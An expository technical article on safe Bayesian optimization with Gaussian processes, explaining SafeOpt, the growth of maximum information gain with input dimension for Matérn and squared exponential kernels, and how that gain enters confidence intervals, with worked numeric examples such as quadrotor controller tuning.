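# How maximum information gain and confidence widths grow with input dimension in kernelized safe exploration

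## Safe exploration with Gaussian processes and the quantities it uses

Safe exploration means learning about an unknown function by experiment when some experiments must never be run. Badly chosen controller settings may crash a robot, and badly chosen stimulation may cause a patient pain. One family of methods models the function with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives a prediction and its uncertainty at every input. The learner tries an input only if the prediction, minus an allowance for the uncertainty, meets a safety threshold. Each result lowers the uncertainty at nearby inputs, so more inputs then qualify.

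The best-known algorithm of this kind is SafeOpt. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* and ran it on movie ratings and on recordings of spinal cord stimulation in rats. SafeOpt's guarantees depend on the maximum information gain. For the most common models, the known bounds on this quantity include an exponent that depends on the input dimension d (the number of real coordinates of the input).

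### A controller with d gains

Suppose an engineer wants to tune a controller with d gains, which set how strongly it reacts to each kind of error. Each gain is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a setting is a point x in the unit cube [0,1]^d. A trial at x gives noisy measurements of the performance f(x), which the engineer wants to make large, and of a safety margin g(x), such as the smallest distance to an obstacle during a flight. The setting is safe if g(x) ≥ 0. The engineer knows neither function, but she has a small set S₀ of safe settings to start from, perhaps sluggish ones from a simulation. No trial may use an unsafe setting. Because the measurements are noisy, this rule can hold only with high probability, at least 1 − δ over the whole sequence of trials for some small δ.

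The example follows *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016), which extended SafeOpt to several safety functions separate from performance. Its first experiment tuned d = 2 gains of a quadrotor's position controller. Each gain ranged from −0.6 to 0.1, which deliberately included settings certain to crash. The search began at the poor but stable setting (−0.4, −0.4). After 30 flights, it had found a controller with a fast, smooth response without trying any unsafe settings. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) builds on SafeOpt for the same kind of task.

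### Kernels and the posterior

To infer anything about an untried setting, the learner needs an assumption that links it to the settings already tried. The kernel k(x, x′) supplies the link: it states how strongly the function's values at x and x′ correlate, on a scale where k(x, x) = 1. The squared exponential (SE) kernel is

k(x, x′) = exp(−r²/(2l²)),

where r is the distance between the two inputs and l is the lengthscale, the distance over which the function changes appreciably. It describes extremely smooth functions. The Matérn kernels form a family with a smoothness parameter ν, and smaller ν means rougher functions. Two members have short formulas: exp(−r/l) for ν = 1/2, and (1 + √3 r/l) exp(−√3 r/l) for ν = 3/2. As Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, the SE kernel is the limit of the family as ν goes to infinity.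 The kernels differ most at short range. At a tenth of a lengthscale the SE correlation is 0.995, the Matérn correlation for ν = 3/2 is 0.987, and for ν = 1/2 it is only 0.905.

Suppose the learner has run t trials at x₁, …, x_t and collected the measurements y_t = (y₁, …, y_t), each with noise of variance λ. Let K_t be the t × t matrix of kernel values between the tried inputs, and k_t(x) the vector of kernel values between x and each of them. The posterior mean and posterior standard deviation at x are then

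μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ y_t

σ_t(x) = √( k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ k_t(x) ).

The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The standard deviation σ_t starts at 1 and falls as trials accumulate nearby. It depends only on where the trials were made, not on the measured values. With the SE kernel, λ = 0.01 and a single trial, σ₁ is 0.14 at a tenth of a lengthscale from the trial, 0.80 at one lengthscale and 0.99 at two. A measurement therefore gives almost no information about points more than about two lengthscales away.

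The lengthscale is therefore the natural unit for the size of the problem. In their quadrotor experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues used the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 and l = 0.05 on a range of 0.7. Each side of the square was thus 14 lengthscales long, and the square held 196 cells one lengthscale across. With six gains, each ranging over 14 lengthscales, there would be about 7.5 million cells.

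### Fixed functions and random functions

The formulas above compute a prediction and an uncertainty, σ_t, from data. Whether the true function lies within some multiple of σ_t of the prediction depends on what we assume about that function, and the literature uses two assumptions.

The first takes the function as fixed and limits its complexity. Every kernel k has a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions consisting of the weighted sums Σ aᵢ k(·, xᵢ) and their limits. The squared norm of such a sum is Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). The assumption is that the unknown function's norm is at most some number B. A function g can have a large norm because it takes large values or because it changes rapidly. When k(x, x) = 1, its norm is at least |g(x)| at every x. With the SE kernel, a function that falls from 1 to −1 over one lengthscale has a norm of at least 2.25, and one that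 falls as far in a tenth of a lengthscale has a norm of at least 20.

The norm also gives σ_t a deterministic meaning. Kanagawa and colleagues show that with noise-free data, σ_t(x) is the largest error the posterior mean can make at x for any function of norm 1. For a function of norm B, the error is then at most Bσ_t(x), which is why B appears in the confidence intervals that safe exploration uses.

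The second assumption is that the function is a random draw from the Gaussian process. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) analyse both cases in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, which supplied much of the theory behind SafeOpt. Under the norm assumption, only the noise is random, and the guarantee covers every function with norm up to B, even one chosen by an adversary. The guarantee under the random-draw assumption averages over functions as well as noise, so it may fail for an unlucky draw.

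Neither assumption implies the other. When the RKHS has infinite dimension, as it does for the SE and Matérn kernels, a draw from the process lies outside it with probability one. Kanagawa and colleagues give the intuition: if a draw is written as a series and cut off after m terms, its expected squared norm is m, which grows without limit as terms are added. For the SE kernel the gap is slight, because draws still lie in function spaces arbitrarily close to the RKHS. For the Matérn kernels the gap grows with the input dimension d, because draws have smoothness of about ν, while functions in the RKHS have smoothness ν + d/2. This means that their derivatives up to that order are square-integrable (in a weak sense that allows isolated kinks). With ν = 3/2, a finite norm requires such derivatives up to order two when there is one gain, and up to order six when there are nine. An engineer who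 keeps the same Matérn kernel therefore makes a stronger assumption about the controller with each added gain.

SafeOpt's analysis assumes that the function's norm is at most B. Sui and colleagues remark that on a finite set of inputs, with a sufficiently rich kernel, every function has a finite norm, so the assumption always holds for some B. The engineer still has to choose a value for B, and the guarantee no longer holds if that value is too small.

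### One round of SafeOpt

SafeOpt works on a finite grid of inputs. At the start of round t it computes, for each input and for both f and g, the interval

μ_{t−1}(x) ± β_t σ_{t−1}(x).

The factor β_t, which many papers write as √β_t, is the confidence multiplier. The confidence width is the length of the interval, 2β_tσ_{t−1}(x). In the theory, β_t is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval in every round contains the true value. The original algorithm also intersects each new interval with the earlier ones at the same input, so its bounds never loosen.

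Next the algorithm forms the certified safe set S_t, which contains the starting set and every input whose lower bound on g is at least zero. Suppose the first trial returns a safety margin of 1, with the SE kernel, λ = 0.01 and a multiplier of 2 on the standard deviation. The lower bound then stays above zero out to 0.46 lengthscales from the tried input, and the algorithm may try any input within that distance. Far from all data, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the lower bound is −2 and cannot certify any input there as safe.

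The 2015 version assumed a Lipschitz constant L, a cap on how much g can change per unit of distance. It certified x′ if some input x already in the safe set had a lower bound of at least L times the distance from x to x′. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped L for their flights because it is hard to choose. Too large a value makes the search too conservative, and too small a value makes it unsafe. They proved that the version without L stays safe but found it difficult to prove that it explores fully. Bottero, Luis and colleagues later gave an exploration proof in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) for their own algorithm, which certifies inputs from the Gaussian process alone.

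Within S_t, SafeOpt identifies two groups of inputs. The possible maximizers are those whose upper bound on f is at least as high as the best lower bound on f anywhere in S_t. The expanders are those where a measurement could enlarge the safe set. SafeOpt tests for an expander by checking whether at least one new input would qualify as safe if a measurement at the tested input returned the upper bound on g. The original 2015 version uses the Lipschitz constant L for this check, while *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes a version that doesn't need one.

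In each round, the engineer tests whichever member of the two groups has the widest interval, adds the measurements to the data, and recomputes μ_t and σ_t. Early on, the widest intervals tend to lie at the edge of the safe set, so the search mostly moves outward. The safe set grows in steps, staying the same for several rounds while the intervals shrink and then expanding when a lower bound crosses zero.

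A search that ignores expanders can stall, even when the only goal is good performance. Sui and colleagues drew 100 random functions on a 50 × 50 grid and started from 100 different safe points on each. They compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tries the certified input with the highest upper bound. After 100 trials, the simpler rule was on average further than SafeOpt from the best value that a safe search could reach. In some runs it never tried low-valued boundary points that had better regions beyond them. Bottero and colleagues show the same failure in one dimension with a different selection rule.

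In the quadrotor flights, Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed the multiplier at 2 instead of using the value from their own theorem, which they describe as possibly too conservative for experiments. Fixing it at 2 roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial rather than over the whole sequence. Their 30 safe flights are good evidence for the method with a hand-set multiplier, but they do not test the theoretical one.

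### The reachable safe set

No safe learner can guarantee finding the best setting in the whole safe region, {x : g(x) ≥ 0}. If unsafe settings split the region into two separate parts and the starting set lies in one, the learner has no permitted way to gather evidence about the other. *BOATS* (2024), which applies SafeOpt to the control of thermoacoustic systems, mentions this limitation as a practical concern.

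Sui and colleagues therefore compare their algorithm with a more modest target. Suppose the learner knew g to within an accuracy ε everywhere on a set S. With the Lipschitz constant L it could extend S to

R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x : g(x′) − ε − L·‖x − x′‖ ≥ 0 for some x′ in S}.

The reachable safe set is the set obtained by starting from S₀ and repeating this step until it adds no new points. With L = 2, ε = 0.1 and a margin of 1 at the starting point, the first step extends 0.45 in every direction. The steps get shorter as the margin falls, and their length reaches zero where g has dropped to ε, slightly inside the true boundary. On a grid, expansion ends sooner because each step must reach at least the next grid point.

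SafeOpt's convergence theorem guarantees, with high probability, a setting within ε of the best in this set after a finite number of trials. Sui and colleagues say it is easy to see that a learner with accuracy ε can certify nothing outside the set, which is true if the learner uses only the Lipschitz constant. A kernel carries more information than this constant, so a learner that uses the kernel may certify inputs that the constant alone would rule out. Bottero and colleagues therefore define reachability through the Gaussian process. Their one-step extension contains the inputs that would be certified under every posterior whose intervals contain the true values and whose uncertainty β_tσ_t is at most ε on the current set.

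### Maximum information gain

Srinivas and colleagues connected β_t to a question from experimental design, which is how much T measurements can reveal about the function. They measure this by the mutual information between the function and the measurements, or how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. For a Gaussian process with tried inputs A and kernel matrix K_A, the mutual information is ½ log det(I + K_A/λ). The maximum information gain γ_T is the largest value of this expression over all choices of T inputs.

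A calculation with two inputs, using λ = 0.01 and natural logarithms, shows how information gain behaves. One measurement gives ½ log(1 + 1/λ) = 2.31. If two inputs have correlation ρ, the determinant is (1 + 1/λ)² − (ρ/λ)². Two inputs very far apart have ρ close to 0 and together give 4.61, about twice the gain of one. At one lengthscale apart under the SE kernel, they give 4.39. Two measurements at the same input have ρ = 1 and give only 2.65, because the second only helps average out the noise in the first. A high γ_T therefore means that the domain contains many inputs whose values are only weakly correlated.

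A new trial at x adds ½ log(1 + σ_t(x)²/λ) to the information gain, where σ_t is the posterior standard deviation, so the most informative next input is the one with the largest σ_t. Finding the best set of T inputs is NP-hard, but Srinivas and colleagues show that always taking the most uncertain input achieves at least a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, of the maximum gain γ_T. Since σ_t does not depend on the measured values, one can estimate γ_T before running any trials. It depends only on the kernel, the domain, the noise level and T. γ_T is the maximum over the whole cube, but a safe learner can sample only where it has certified safety, so its actual gain can be much smaller.

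Under the norm assumption, γ_t enters the multiplier directly. Bottero and colleagues use the form

β_t = B + R√(2(γ_t + ln(e/δ))),

where R bounds the size of the noise. With B = 2, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a gain of 50 gives a multiplier of 3.0, and a gain of 5,000 gives 12.0. In the earlier example, with its single measured margin of 1, the smaller multiplier certifies settings out to 0.30 lengthscales. The larger one certifies nothing, not even the setting just measured, until the engineer has repeated the trial.

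Input dimension affects safe exploration through the growth of the information gain γ_T, for which Srinivas and colleagues' bound under the SE kernel is of order (log T)^(d+1). A larger information gain raises the multiplier, which widens every interval and leaves fewer inputs with a lower bound above zero.

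## How fast maximum information gain grows with dimension

The information gained from a thousand trials depends heavily on where the learner makes them. The least informative plan repeats a single input. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) calculates its gain as ½ ln(1 + T/λ), which is only 5.8 for T = 1,000 and λ = 0.01. No trial can add more information than the first, so T trials can give at most (T/2) ln(1 + 1/λ), or 2,308 in this case. A plan comes close to this linear cap only if its inputs are nearly uncorrelated, so that each trial barely reduces the uncertainty at later ones.

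The input dimension determines how long a learner can stay near the cap. The quadrotor flights used a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 on a range 14 lengthscales long. Two inputs three lengthscales apart have a correlation of about 0.03, and each axis has room for five values at that spacing. With two controller gains, the lattice has 25 points, so after a few dozen trials every new trial lies near an earlier one. With six gains, it has 15,625 points, so the learner could place all 1,000 trials on different points and get within one percent of the cap.

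An algorithm can gain less information than the maximum. Iwazaki compared two selection rules over 200 trials on a one-dimensional function. The rule that tries the input with the highest upper bound soon concentrated its trials around the function's peak, and after about 30 trials its information gain grew roughly as slowly as if it were repeating one input. The rule that tries the most uncertain input spread its trials over the whole domain and gained much more information. SafeOpt is closer to the second rule because it tries the candidate with the widest interval. The maximum over its certified set is therefore a more realistic guide to its gain than it would be for an algorithm that only seeks the peak.

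### Effective dimension

Between the two extremes, the gain depends on how many independent features of the function the trials can reveal. The eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂, …, μ_T of the kernel matrix K measure this. Each belongs to a direction, a particular weighted combination of the function's values at the tried inputs, and a large eigenvalue means that the function can vary a lot in that direction compared with the noise. The effective dimension is

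tr(K(K + λI)⁻¹) = Σ μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ).

The sum is a soft count of the directions whose eigenvalues are large relative to the noise variance λ. A direction contributes about 0.99 if its eigenvalue is 100λ, 0.5 if it is λ, and about 0.01 if it is λ/100.

For two inputs with λ = 0.01, the effective dimension is 1.98 when the inputs are very far apart. At one lengthscale apart under the SE kernel, it is 1.97, because measurements this precise can still distinguish the two values. Two trials at the same input have an effective dimension of 0.995, since they measure only one value.

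Each of these directions adds μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ) to the effective dimension and ½ ln(1 + μᵢ/λ) to the information gain. A direction far above the noise adds at most 1 to the effective dimension, but its contribution to the information gain keeps growing as further trials measure it more precisely.

### From a grid to a bound

*Maximum effective dimension and information gain* (Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov, 2026) bounds the effective dimension and then converts the result into a bound on information gain. It defines information gain without the factor ½, so its values are twice γ_T, but the growth rates are the same.

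The first step is to split the kernel into two parts. For the Matérn kernel, the split uses a uniform grid over the unit cube with M + 1 points along each axis, which gives (M + 1)^d points, or order M^d. One part of the kernel describes what the function's values at the grid points determine. Its kernel matrix has rank at most of order M^d, however many trials there are. The other part describes what remains unknown when all the grid values are known exactly. On the diagonal it is at most ε_M², where ε_M is the largest value that a function of norm 1 can take anywhere in the cube while being zero at every grid point. ε_M is also the largest posterior standard deviation that noise-free measurements on the grid would leave.

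The second step counts directions. The part determined by the grid spans about M^d directions, and each adds at most 1 to the effective dimension. In all other directions only the remainder contributes. A direction with eigenvalue μ adds at most μ/λ, and the remainder's eigenvalues sum to at most Tε_M². For some constant C, then,

effective dimension ≤ C (M^d + (T/λ) ε_M²).

This holds for every M and every choice of T inputs, including inputs chosen in response to earlier measurements. A finer grid increases the first term and reduces the second, so the third step is to choose the M that balances them.

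For the Matérn kernel, ε_M is of order M^(−ν). Halving the grid spacing reduces the remaining uncertainty by a factor of 2^ν. The terms balance when M^d = (T/λ) M^(−2ν), which gives M = (T/λ)^(1/(2ν+d)) and an effective dimension of order

(T/λ)^(d/(2ν+d)).

The number of directions rises with dimension, even though the balance gives a coarser grid. For T = 1,000, λ = 0.01 and ν = 3/2, ignoring constants, two gains require 10 grid points per axis, or 100 directions. Six gains require only about 3.6 points per axis, but that makes about 2,150 directions, more than the number of trials.

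For the SE kernel, Janz and colleagues replace the grid with products of Chebyshev polynomials, one factor per coordinate. They expand the kernel in these products and keep the M^d whose degree in every coordinate is below M. Because the SE kernel is very smooth, the remainder shrinks like exp(−cM log M) for some c > 0, faster than any exponential in M. An M of order log(T/λ)/log log(T/λ) is therefore enough, and the effective dimension is at most of order (log(T/λ)/log log(T/λ))^d.

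The last step uses an exact identity. For each eigenvalue μ,

ln(1 + μ/λ) = ∫ μ/(μ + t) dt/t, with t running from λ to infinity.

Summing over the eigenvalues gives the information gain, without the ½, as the integral of the effective dimension over all noise levels t from λ upward, measured on a logarithmic scale. Under the Matérn kernel the effective dimension falls as a power of t, so noise levels close to λ dominate the integral, and the information gain has the same order as the effective dimension. Under the SE kernel the effective dimension falls so slowly that the whole range from λ to T contributes. On a logarithmic scale that range has length log(T/λ), which adds one more factor. For a fixed noise level, the results are

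Matérn: γ_T of order T^(d/(2ν+d))

SE: γ_T of order (log T)^(d+1)/(log log T)^d.

The d in the exponent d + 1 comes from the number of polynomial products, and the 1 comes from the precision with which the trials eventually measure each direction. The exponent in the Matérn rate approaches 1 as d grows. With ν = 3/2, it is 0.25 for one input, 0.40 for two, 0.67 for six and 0.87 for twenty, so in high dimension the maximum gain grows almost in proportion to the number of trials.

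### Matching lower bounds

Janz and colleagues construct sets of inputs whose information gain matches the upper bounds up to constant factors. The exponents in those bounds therefore reflect the kernels, and a tighter proof could not lower them.

For the Matérn kernel, the construction uses frequencies. A kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs is a mixture of waves, and its spectral density gives the weight of each frequency. The Matérn kernel's spectral density falls as ω^(−(2ν+d)) at high frequency ω. The construction places T inputs on a uniform lattice and uses waves whose frequency along each axis takes one of M values, which again gives M^d combinations. Each combination corresponds to a direction with an eigenvalue of order at least T·M^(−(2ν+d)). These eigenvalues stay above the noise as long as M is at most of order (T/λ)^(1/(2ν+d)), the same M that balanced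 the upper bound.

For the SE kernel, the lower-bound proof draws the inputs at random from the cube and shows that some draw must have enough eigenvalues well above the noise. Each of these eigenvalues contributes a term of order log(T/λ) to the information gain, which accounts for the extra factor in the upper bound. The lower bounds are proved for λ between 1 and T, and a smaller λ can only raise the gain.

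These results close a long-standing gap for the SE kernel. The best earlier lower bound that Janz and colleagues list was of order (log T)^(d/2−1)/(log log T)², with roughly half the exponent of the upper bound. It follows from work on regret, the performance an optimizer loses by not knowing the best input. The exponent d + 1 is now known to be correct for the maximum gain, so no sharper analysis of γ_T can reduce it, although an algorithm might still avoid depending on γ_T in full.

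### Earlier bounds and a disputed assumption

The upper bound for the SE kernel has changed little since 2009, when Srinivas and colleagues proved a bound of order (log T)^(d+1). The Matérn bound has changed much more. In 2009 it was of order T^(d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+1))) log T for ν > 1. With ν = 3/2 and six inputs, that exponent is 0.93, while the sharp value is 0.67. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound for a million trials is about 400,000 with the old exponent and 10,000 with the new one. With six inputs, the old bound made a Matérn kernel look barely better than one under which every trial is independent.

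Srinivas and colleagues used the guarantee for greedy selection to bound γ_T through the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix on a fine grid. Controlling that grid was the hard part of the proof. In 2020 Janz, Burt and González lowered the exponent to d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+2)), or 0.82 in this example, by dividing the domain into small cubes and fitting a separate Gaussian process in each.

The exponent d/(2ν+d) first appeared as an upper bound in the work of Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*. They start from Mercer's theorem, which writes the kernel as a series

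k(x, x′) = Σ mⱼ φⱼ(x) φⱼ(x′).

The functions φⱼ are the eigenfunctions, and the numbers mⱼ are the kernel's own eigenvalues in decreasing order, as opposed to those of a matrix built from particular trials. Keeping the first D terms leaves a model with D features, whose information gain grows only like D log T. The remaining terms add at most an amount proportional to T times their total size. For kernels with k(x, x) = 1 the bound is

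γ_T ≤ ½ D ln(1 + T/(λD)) + ½ (T/λ) ψ² Σ_{j>D} mⱼ.

The factor ψ is an assumed upper bound on |φⱼ(x)| for every eigenfunction and every input. Mercer's theorem does not guarantee this bound, because it only fixes the average of φⱼ² at 1 over some distribution of inputs, so an eigenfunction may be small almost everywhere and very large in a few places. This would hardly matter for randomly drawn inputs, but γ_T is a maximum over all choices of inputs, and a learner could concentrate its trials where the later eigenfunctions are large.

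Vakili and colleagues state that the assumption of uniformly bounded eigenfunctions holds for "practically relevant kernels" and cite work on Gaussian process approximations to support this. Janz and colleagues point out that the cited work concerns the eigenfunctions of the Laplacian on an enlarged domain, not those in Mercer's theorem. They also mention two counterexamples to the general claim that smooth kernels satisfy the assumption. Zhou (2002) found a smooth kernel whose eigenfunctions grow without limit, and Minh and colleagues (2006) found a family of continuous kernels on the sphere with the same property. Neither counterexample is an SE or Matérn kernel on a cube, so the assumption may still hold there, but as far as Janz and colleagues know, nobody has verified it for either kernel.

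The Matérn proof has a second gap for rough functions. Lee and Javidi (2025), in *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization*, trace the decay of the eigenvalues mⱼ back to estimates of interpolation error. When d is even, those estimates require ν ≥ 1, although Vakili and colleagues state their bound for all ν > ½. For even d and ν < 1, Lee and Javidi can prove only an exponent of d/(2ν), which is greater than 1, so the bound is weaker than the linear cap.

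In 2025, Iwazaki avoided the eigenfunction assumption by working on a sphere, where the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, the analogues of sine and cosine waves. Individual harmonics can be large at some points, but the squares of all harmonics of the same degree add up to the same constant everywhere, so a learner cannot find a point where a whole degree is unusually large. Iwazaki then transferred the result from the sphere to bounded sets in ordinary space. This gave the exponent d/(2ν+d) for every ν > ½, with an additional logarithmic factor of at most (ln T)². Iwazaki (2026), in *Tighter Regret Lower Bound for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential Kernel*, used the same method to divide the SE bound by (ln ln T)^d.

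The grid argument of Janz and colleagues does not use eigenfunctions. It removes the extra logarithm from the Matérn bound and covers every ν > 0. The dispute over bounded eigenfunctions therefore no longer affects the exponents for the two standard kernels, but it still matters for results that cite the 2020 theorem for other kernels.

### Other kernels

The derivation suggests that the important property of a kernel is how fast its weight on high frequencies falls. Lee and Javidi derive this decay rate for several kernels beyond the usual two. Their own information-gain bounds use the theorem of Vakili and colleagues, so they need its assumption about eigenfunctions. The decay rates do not need that assumption, and inserting them into the results of Janz and colleagues gives the growth rates below.

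| Kernel | Weight at high frequency ω | Growth of γ_T |
|---|---|---|
| Matérn | ω^(−(2ν+d)) | T^(d/(2ν+d)) |
| exp(−(r/l)^α), with 0 < α < 2 | ω^(−(α+d)) | T^(d/(α+d)) |
| Piecewise polynomial of order q ≥ 1 | ω^(−(2q+1+d)) | T^(d/(2q+1+d)) |
| Rational quadratic | roughly exp(−cω) | at most (log T)^(d+1) |
| Squared exponential | exp(−cω²) | (log T)^(d+1)/(log log T)^d |

When α = 2, the kernel in the second row is the SE kernel with a rescaled lengthscale, and the gain grows logarithmically with T. When α = 1.9, the gain grows as a power of T, with exponent 0.76 for six input dimensions. This happens because the kernel has a slight kink at r = 0 for any α below 2, and representing a kink requires many high frequencies.

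A rational quadratic kernel, (1 + r²/(2al²))^(−a), is an average of SE kernels with different lengthscales. The shorter lengthscales put more weight on high frequencies, which removes the log log factor but leaves the logarithm's exponent at d + 1. Janz and colleagues show that if the weight at frequency ω falls like exp(−cω^s), the log log factor appears for every s > 1 and is absent at s = 1. For s below 1, the exponent increases to d/s + 1.

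In all five rows the input dimension appears in the exponent, because each kernel allows the function to vary freely in every combination of coordinates. It disappears from the exponent only when the kernel limits those combinations. For example, a linear kernel has d features, and Srinivas and colleagues give it a bound of d log T.

### What "exponential in d" means

For a fixed input dimension d, the SE rate grows more slowly than any power of T, and the Matérn rate grows more slowly than T. The information gain is often described as exponential in d, which can mislead, because the exponential quantity is the number of directions at a given resolution. For example, a grid with five points per axis has 25 points in two dimensions, 3,125 in five and about 9.8 million in ten.

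The rates also hold only for a fixed d as T grows. Each hides a constant factor that depends on d, the lengthscale and the smoothness ν, so inserting increasing values of d at a fixed T does not give the gain. For T = 1,000, (ln T)^(d+1) is about 330 at d = 2 and about 109,000 at d = 5, but with λ = 0.01 the gain cannot exceed the linear cap of 2,308. Dividing by (ln ln T)^d reduces the two values to 88 and about 4,000, and the second is still above the cap.

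The same mistake can even put kernels in the wrong order. For six inputs and T/λ = 100,000, the effective dimension without constants is about 2,150 for the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 and about 10,900 for the SE kernel, which would mean that the much smoother SE kernel has five times as many directions to learn. The Matérn number overtakes the SE number for large enough T, because a power of T eventually exceeds any power of log T, but at this T we can't learn anything about either kernel from the comparison.

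The lengthscale helps show when the rates start to apply. The remainder ε_M begins to fall only when the grid spacing is below about one lengthscale. In the quadrotor example, this takes about 14^d points, one per lengthscale-wide cell. The effective dimension cannot exceed the number of trials T, so a grid with more than T points gives no useful bound. The grid argument therefore improves on the linear cap after a few hundred trials with two gains, but only after millions with six.

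Iwazaki gives a similar warning about his 2025 regret bounds. The bounds contain no power of log T that grows with d, but their hidden constants depend on d. If d grows with T, even as slowly as ln T, the bounds can grow faster than T.

For a particular problem, an engineer can avoid the constants by computing a bound on γ_T. Srinivas and colleagues point out that, because the greedy plan achieves at least 63 percent of γ_T, dividing its gain by 0.63 gives an upper bound. However, each step requires finding the most uncertain input in the whole cube, and this search also becomes harder as d grows.

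### Counting directions in a solvable case

The eigenvalues have a simple formula in one special case, so we can see what happens at a fixed T without hidden constants. Suppose each input coordinate is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1, and the kernel is the SE kernel with l = 1/√2, about 0.71, so that k(x, x′) = exp(−r²).

When d = 1, the function exp(−x²/2) is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue ½, because averaging exp(−(x − y)²) exp(−y²/2) over the Gaussian distribution of y gives ½ exp(−x²/2). The general formula in Rasmussen and Williams's textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006) gives the remaining eigenvalues as ¼, ⅛ and so on. The eigenvalues sum to 1, as they must, because their sum is the average prior variance k(x, x), which is 1.

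With d coordinates the kernel is a product of one-dimensional kernels, so its eigenvalues are products as well. Each eigenvalue has one index kᵢ = 0, 1, 2, … per coordinate and equals

2^(−(d+|k|)), where |k| = k₁ + … + k_d.

After T trials, a direction with eigenvalue m is at or above the noise level when Tm/λ ≥ 1. Suppose T/λ = 2^20, which is about a million trials when λ = 1. The directions at or above the noise level are then those with d + |k| ≤ 20. There are C(20, d) of them, because that is the number of ways to choose d nonnegative integers whose sum is at most 20 − d.

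There are C(m−1, d−1) eigenvalues equal to 2^(−m), so together they account for a share C(m−1, d−1)·2^(−m) of the prior variance. This is the probability that the d-th head in a series of fair coin tosses comes on toss m. The share in all directions at or above the noise is therefore the probability of at least d heads in 20 tosses.

The table also includes an upper bound on the average information gain. For random inputs, the average gain is at most ½ Σ ln(1 + Tmⱼ/λ), a 2008 result by Seeger, Kakade and Foster that Janz and colleagues restate. With T = 2^20 and λ = 1, the linear cap is about 363,000.

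| Input dimension d | Directions at or above the noise | Share of prior variance | Average gain at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | over 99.99% | 67 |
| 2 | 190 | over 99.99% | 418 |
| 5 | 15,504 | 99.4% | 18,600 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 59% | 305,000 |
| 15 | 15,504 | 2% | 363,000 (the cap) |

Going from one input to five multiplies the number of directions the learner has to resolve by 775, but a million trials still capture nearly all of the variance. At ten inputs, the trials capture only 59 percent of the variance, and the bound on the gain is already 84 percent of the cap. At fifteen, the variance is spread so thinly over so many directions that nearly all of them are below the noise. The number at or above the noise therefore falls back to its value at five, but the function is no easier to learn, because a million trials leave most of the initial uncertainty at a typical new input, and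 σ_t there remains close to 1.

The count of directions also shows that the logarithmic rate appears only at larger T as the dimension grows. Doubling the number of trials from a million raises the count from C(20, d) to C(21, d). This adds 5 percent more directions for one input, 31 percent for five and 91 percent for ten, so with ten inputs the count is still growing almost in proportion to T. At d = 10, T/λ would have to reach about 2^109 before a doubling added only 10 percent.

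These figures are averages over random inputs, not the worst case that defines γ_T. The difference is extreme here because Gaussian inputs are unbounded. Even with d = 1, a learner that chose its own inputs could space them far enough apart to reach the cap of 363,000, while random inputs gain at most 67 on average. Inputs in a bounded cube cannot be spread out indefinitely. The lower-bound proof by Janz and colleagues for the SE kernel shows that inputs drawn uniformly at random from such a cube can already reach the worst-case order of growth.

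## How information gain enters the confidence interval

The posterior mean can be wrong at a setting for two reasons. The engineer has not tried every setting, so even exact measurements would leave part of the function unknown, and her actual measurements contain noise. Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits*, show that σ_t accounts for both. The posterior mean at x is a weighted sum of the measurements, with weights z = (K_t + λI)⁻¹k_t(x), and

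σ_t(x)² = e(x)² + λ‖z‖².

Here e(x) is the largest error that the weighted sum could make at x, without noise, for any function of norm 1.

For a function of norm B, the unknown part therefore contributes an error of at most Bσ_t(x). The noise contributes z₁ε₁ + … + z_tε_t, where ε_s is the noise in trial s. Suppose each noise term is sub-Gaussian with parameter R, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. If the engineer settles all her inputs before the first trial (a fixed design), the weights are constants. The weighted sum then behaves like a single noise term of size R‖z‖, which is at most (R/√λ)σ_t(x). For this case Vakili and colleagues obtain the multiplier

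β = B + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(1/δ)).

With λ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the confidence-width multiplier equals B + 3.0R, whatever the kernel, the number of trials or the input dimension. This value covers only one side of the interval at one input. To cover both sides at every point of a grid, the engineer divides δ by twice the number of points. On a grid with 100 values per axis, the noise term rises to 5.4R for two gains, 8.1R for six and 14.0R for twenty. It grows like the square root of d because the number of grid points, 100^d, enters only through its logarithm.

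### Trials that depend on past noise

The fixed-design interval requires inputs that are independent of the noise. A rule that always tries the most uncertain input in the whole cube meets this requirement, because σ_t depends only on which inputs have been tried. SafeOpt violates it because an input joins the certified set only after nearby measurements are high enough, so the noise in those measurements affects which inputs the engineer tries next.

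An artificial example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the function's values at 400 inputs are uncorrelated, and that its value at one further input x₀ is their sum divided by 20. The true function is zero everywhere, the noise is normal with standard deviation 1, and λ = 1. The engineer measures each of the 400 inputs once, accepts every positive result, and repeats every negative one eight times. The repeats average out only the negative noise, so each estimate is too high by 0.16 on average. Together, these errors make the estimate at x₀ too high by 3.2 on average, although σ_t(x₀) is only 0.55.

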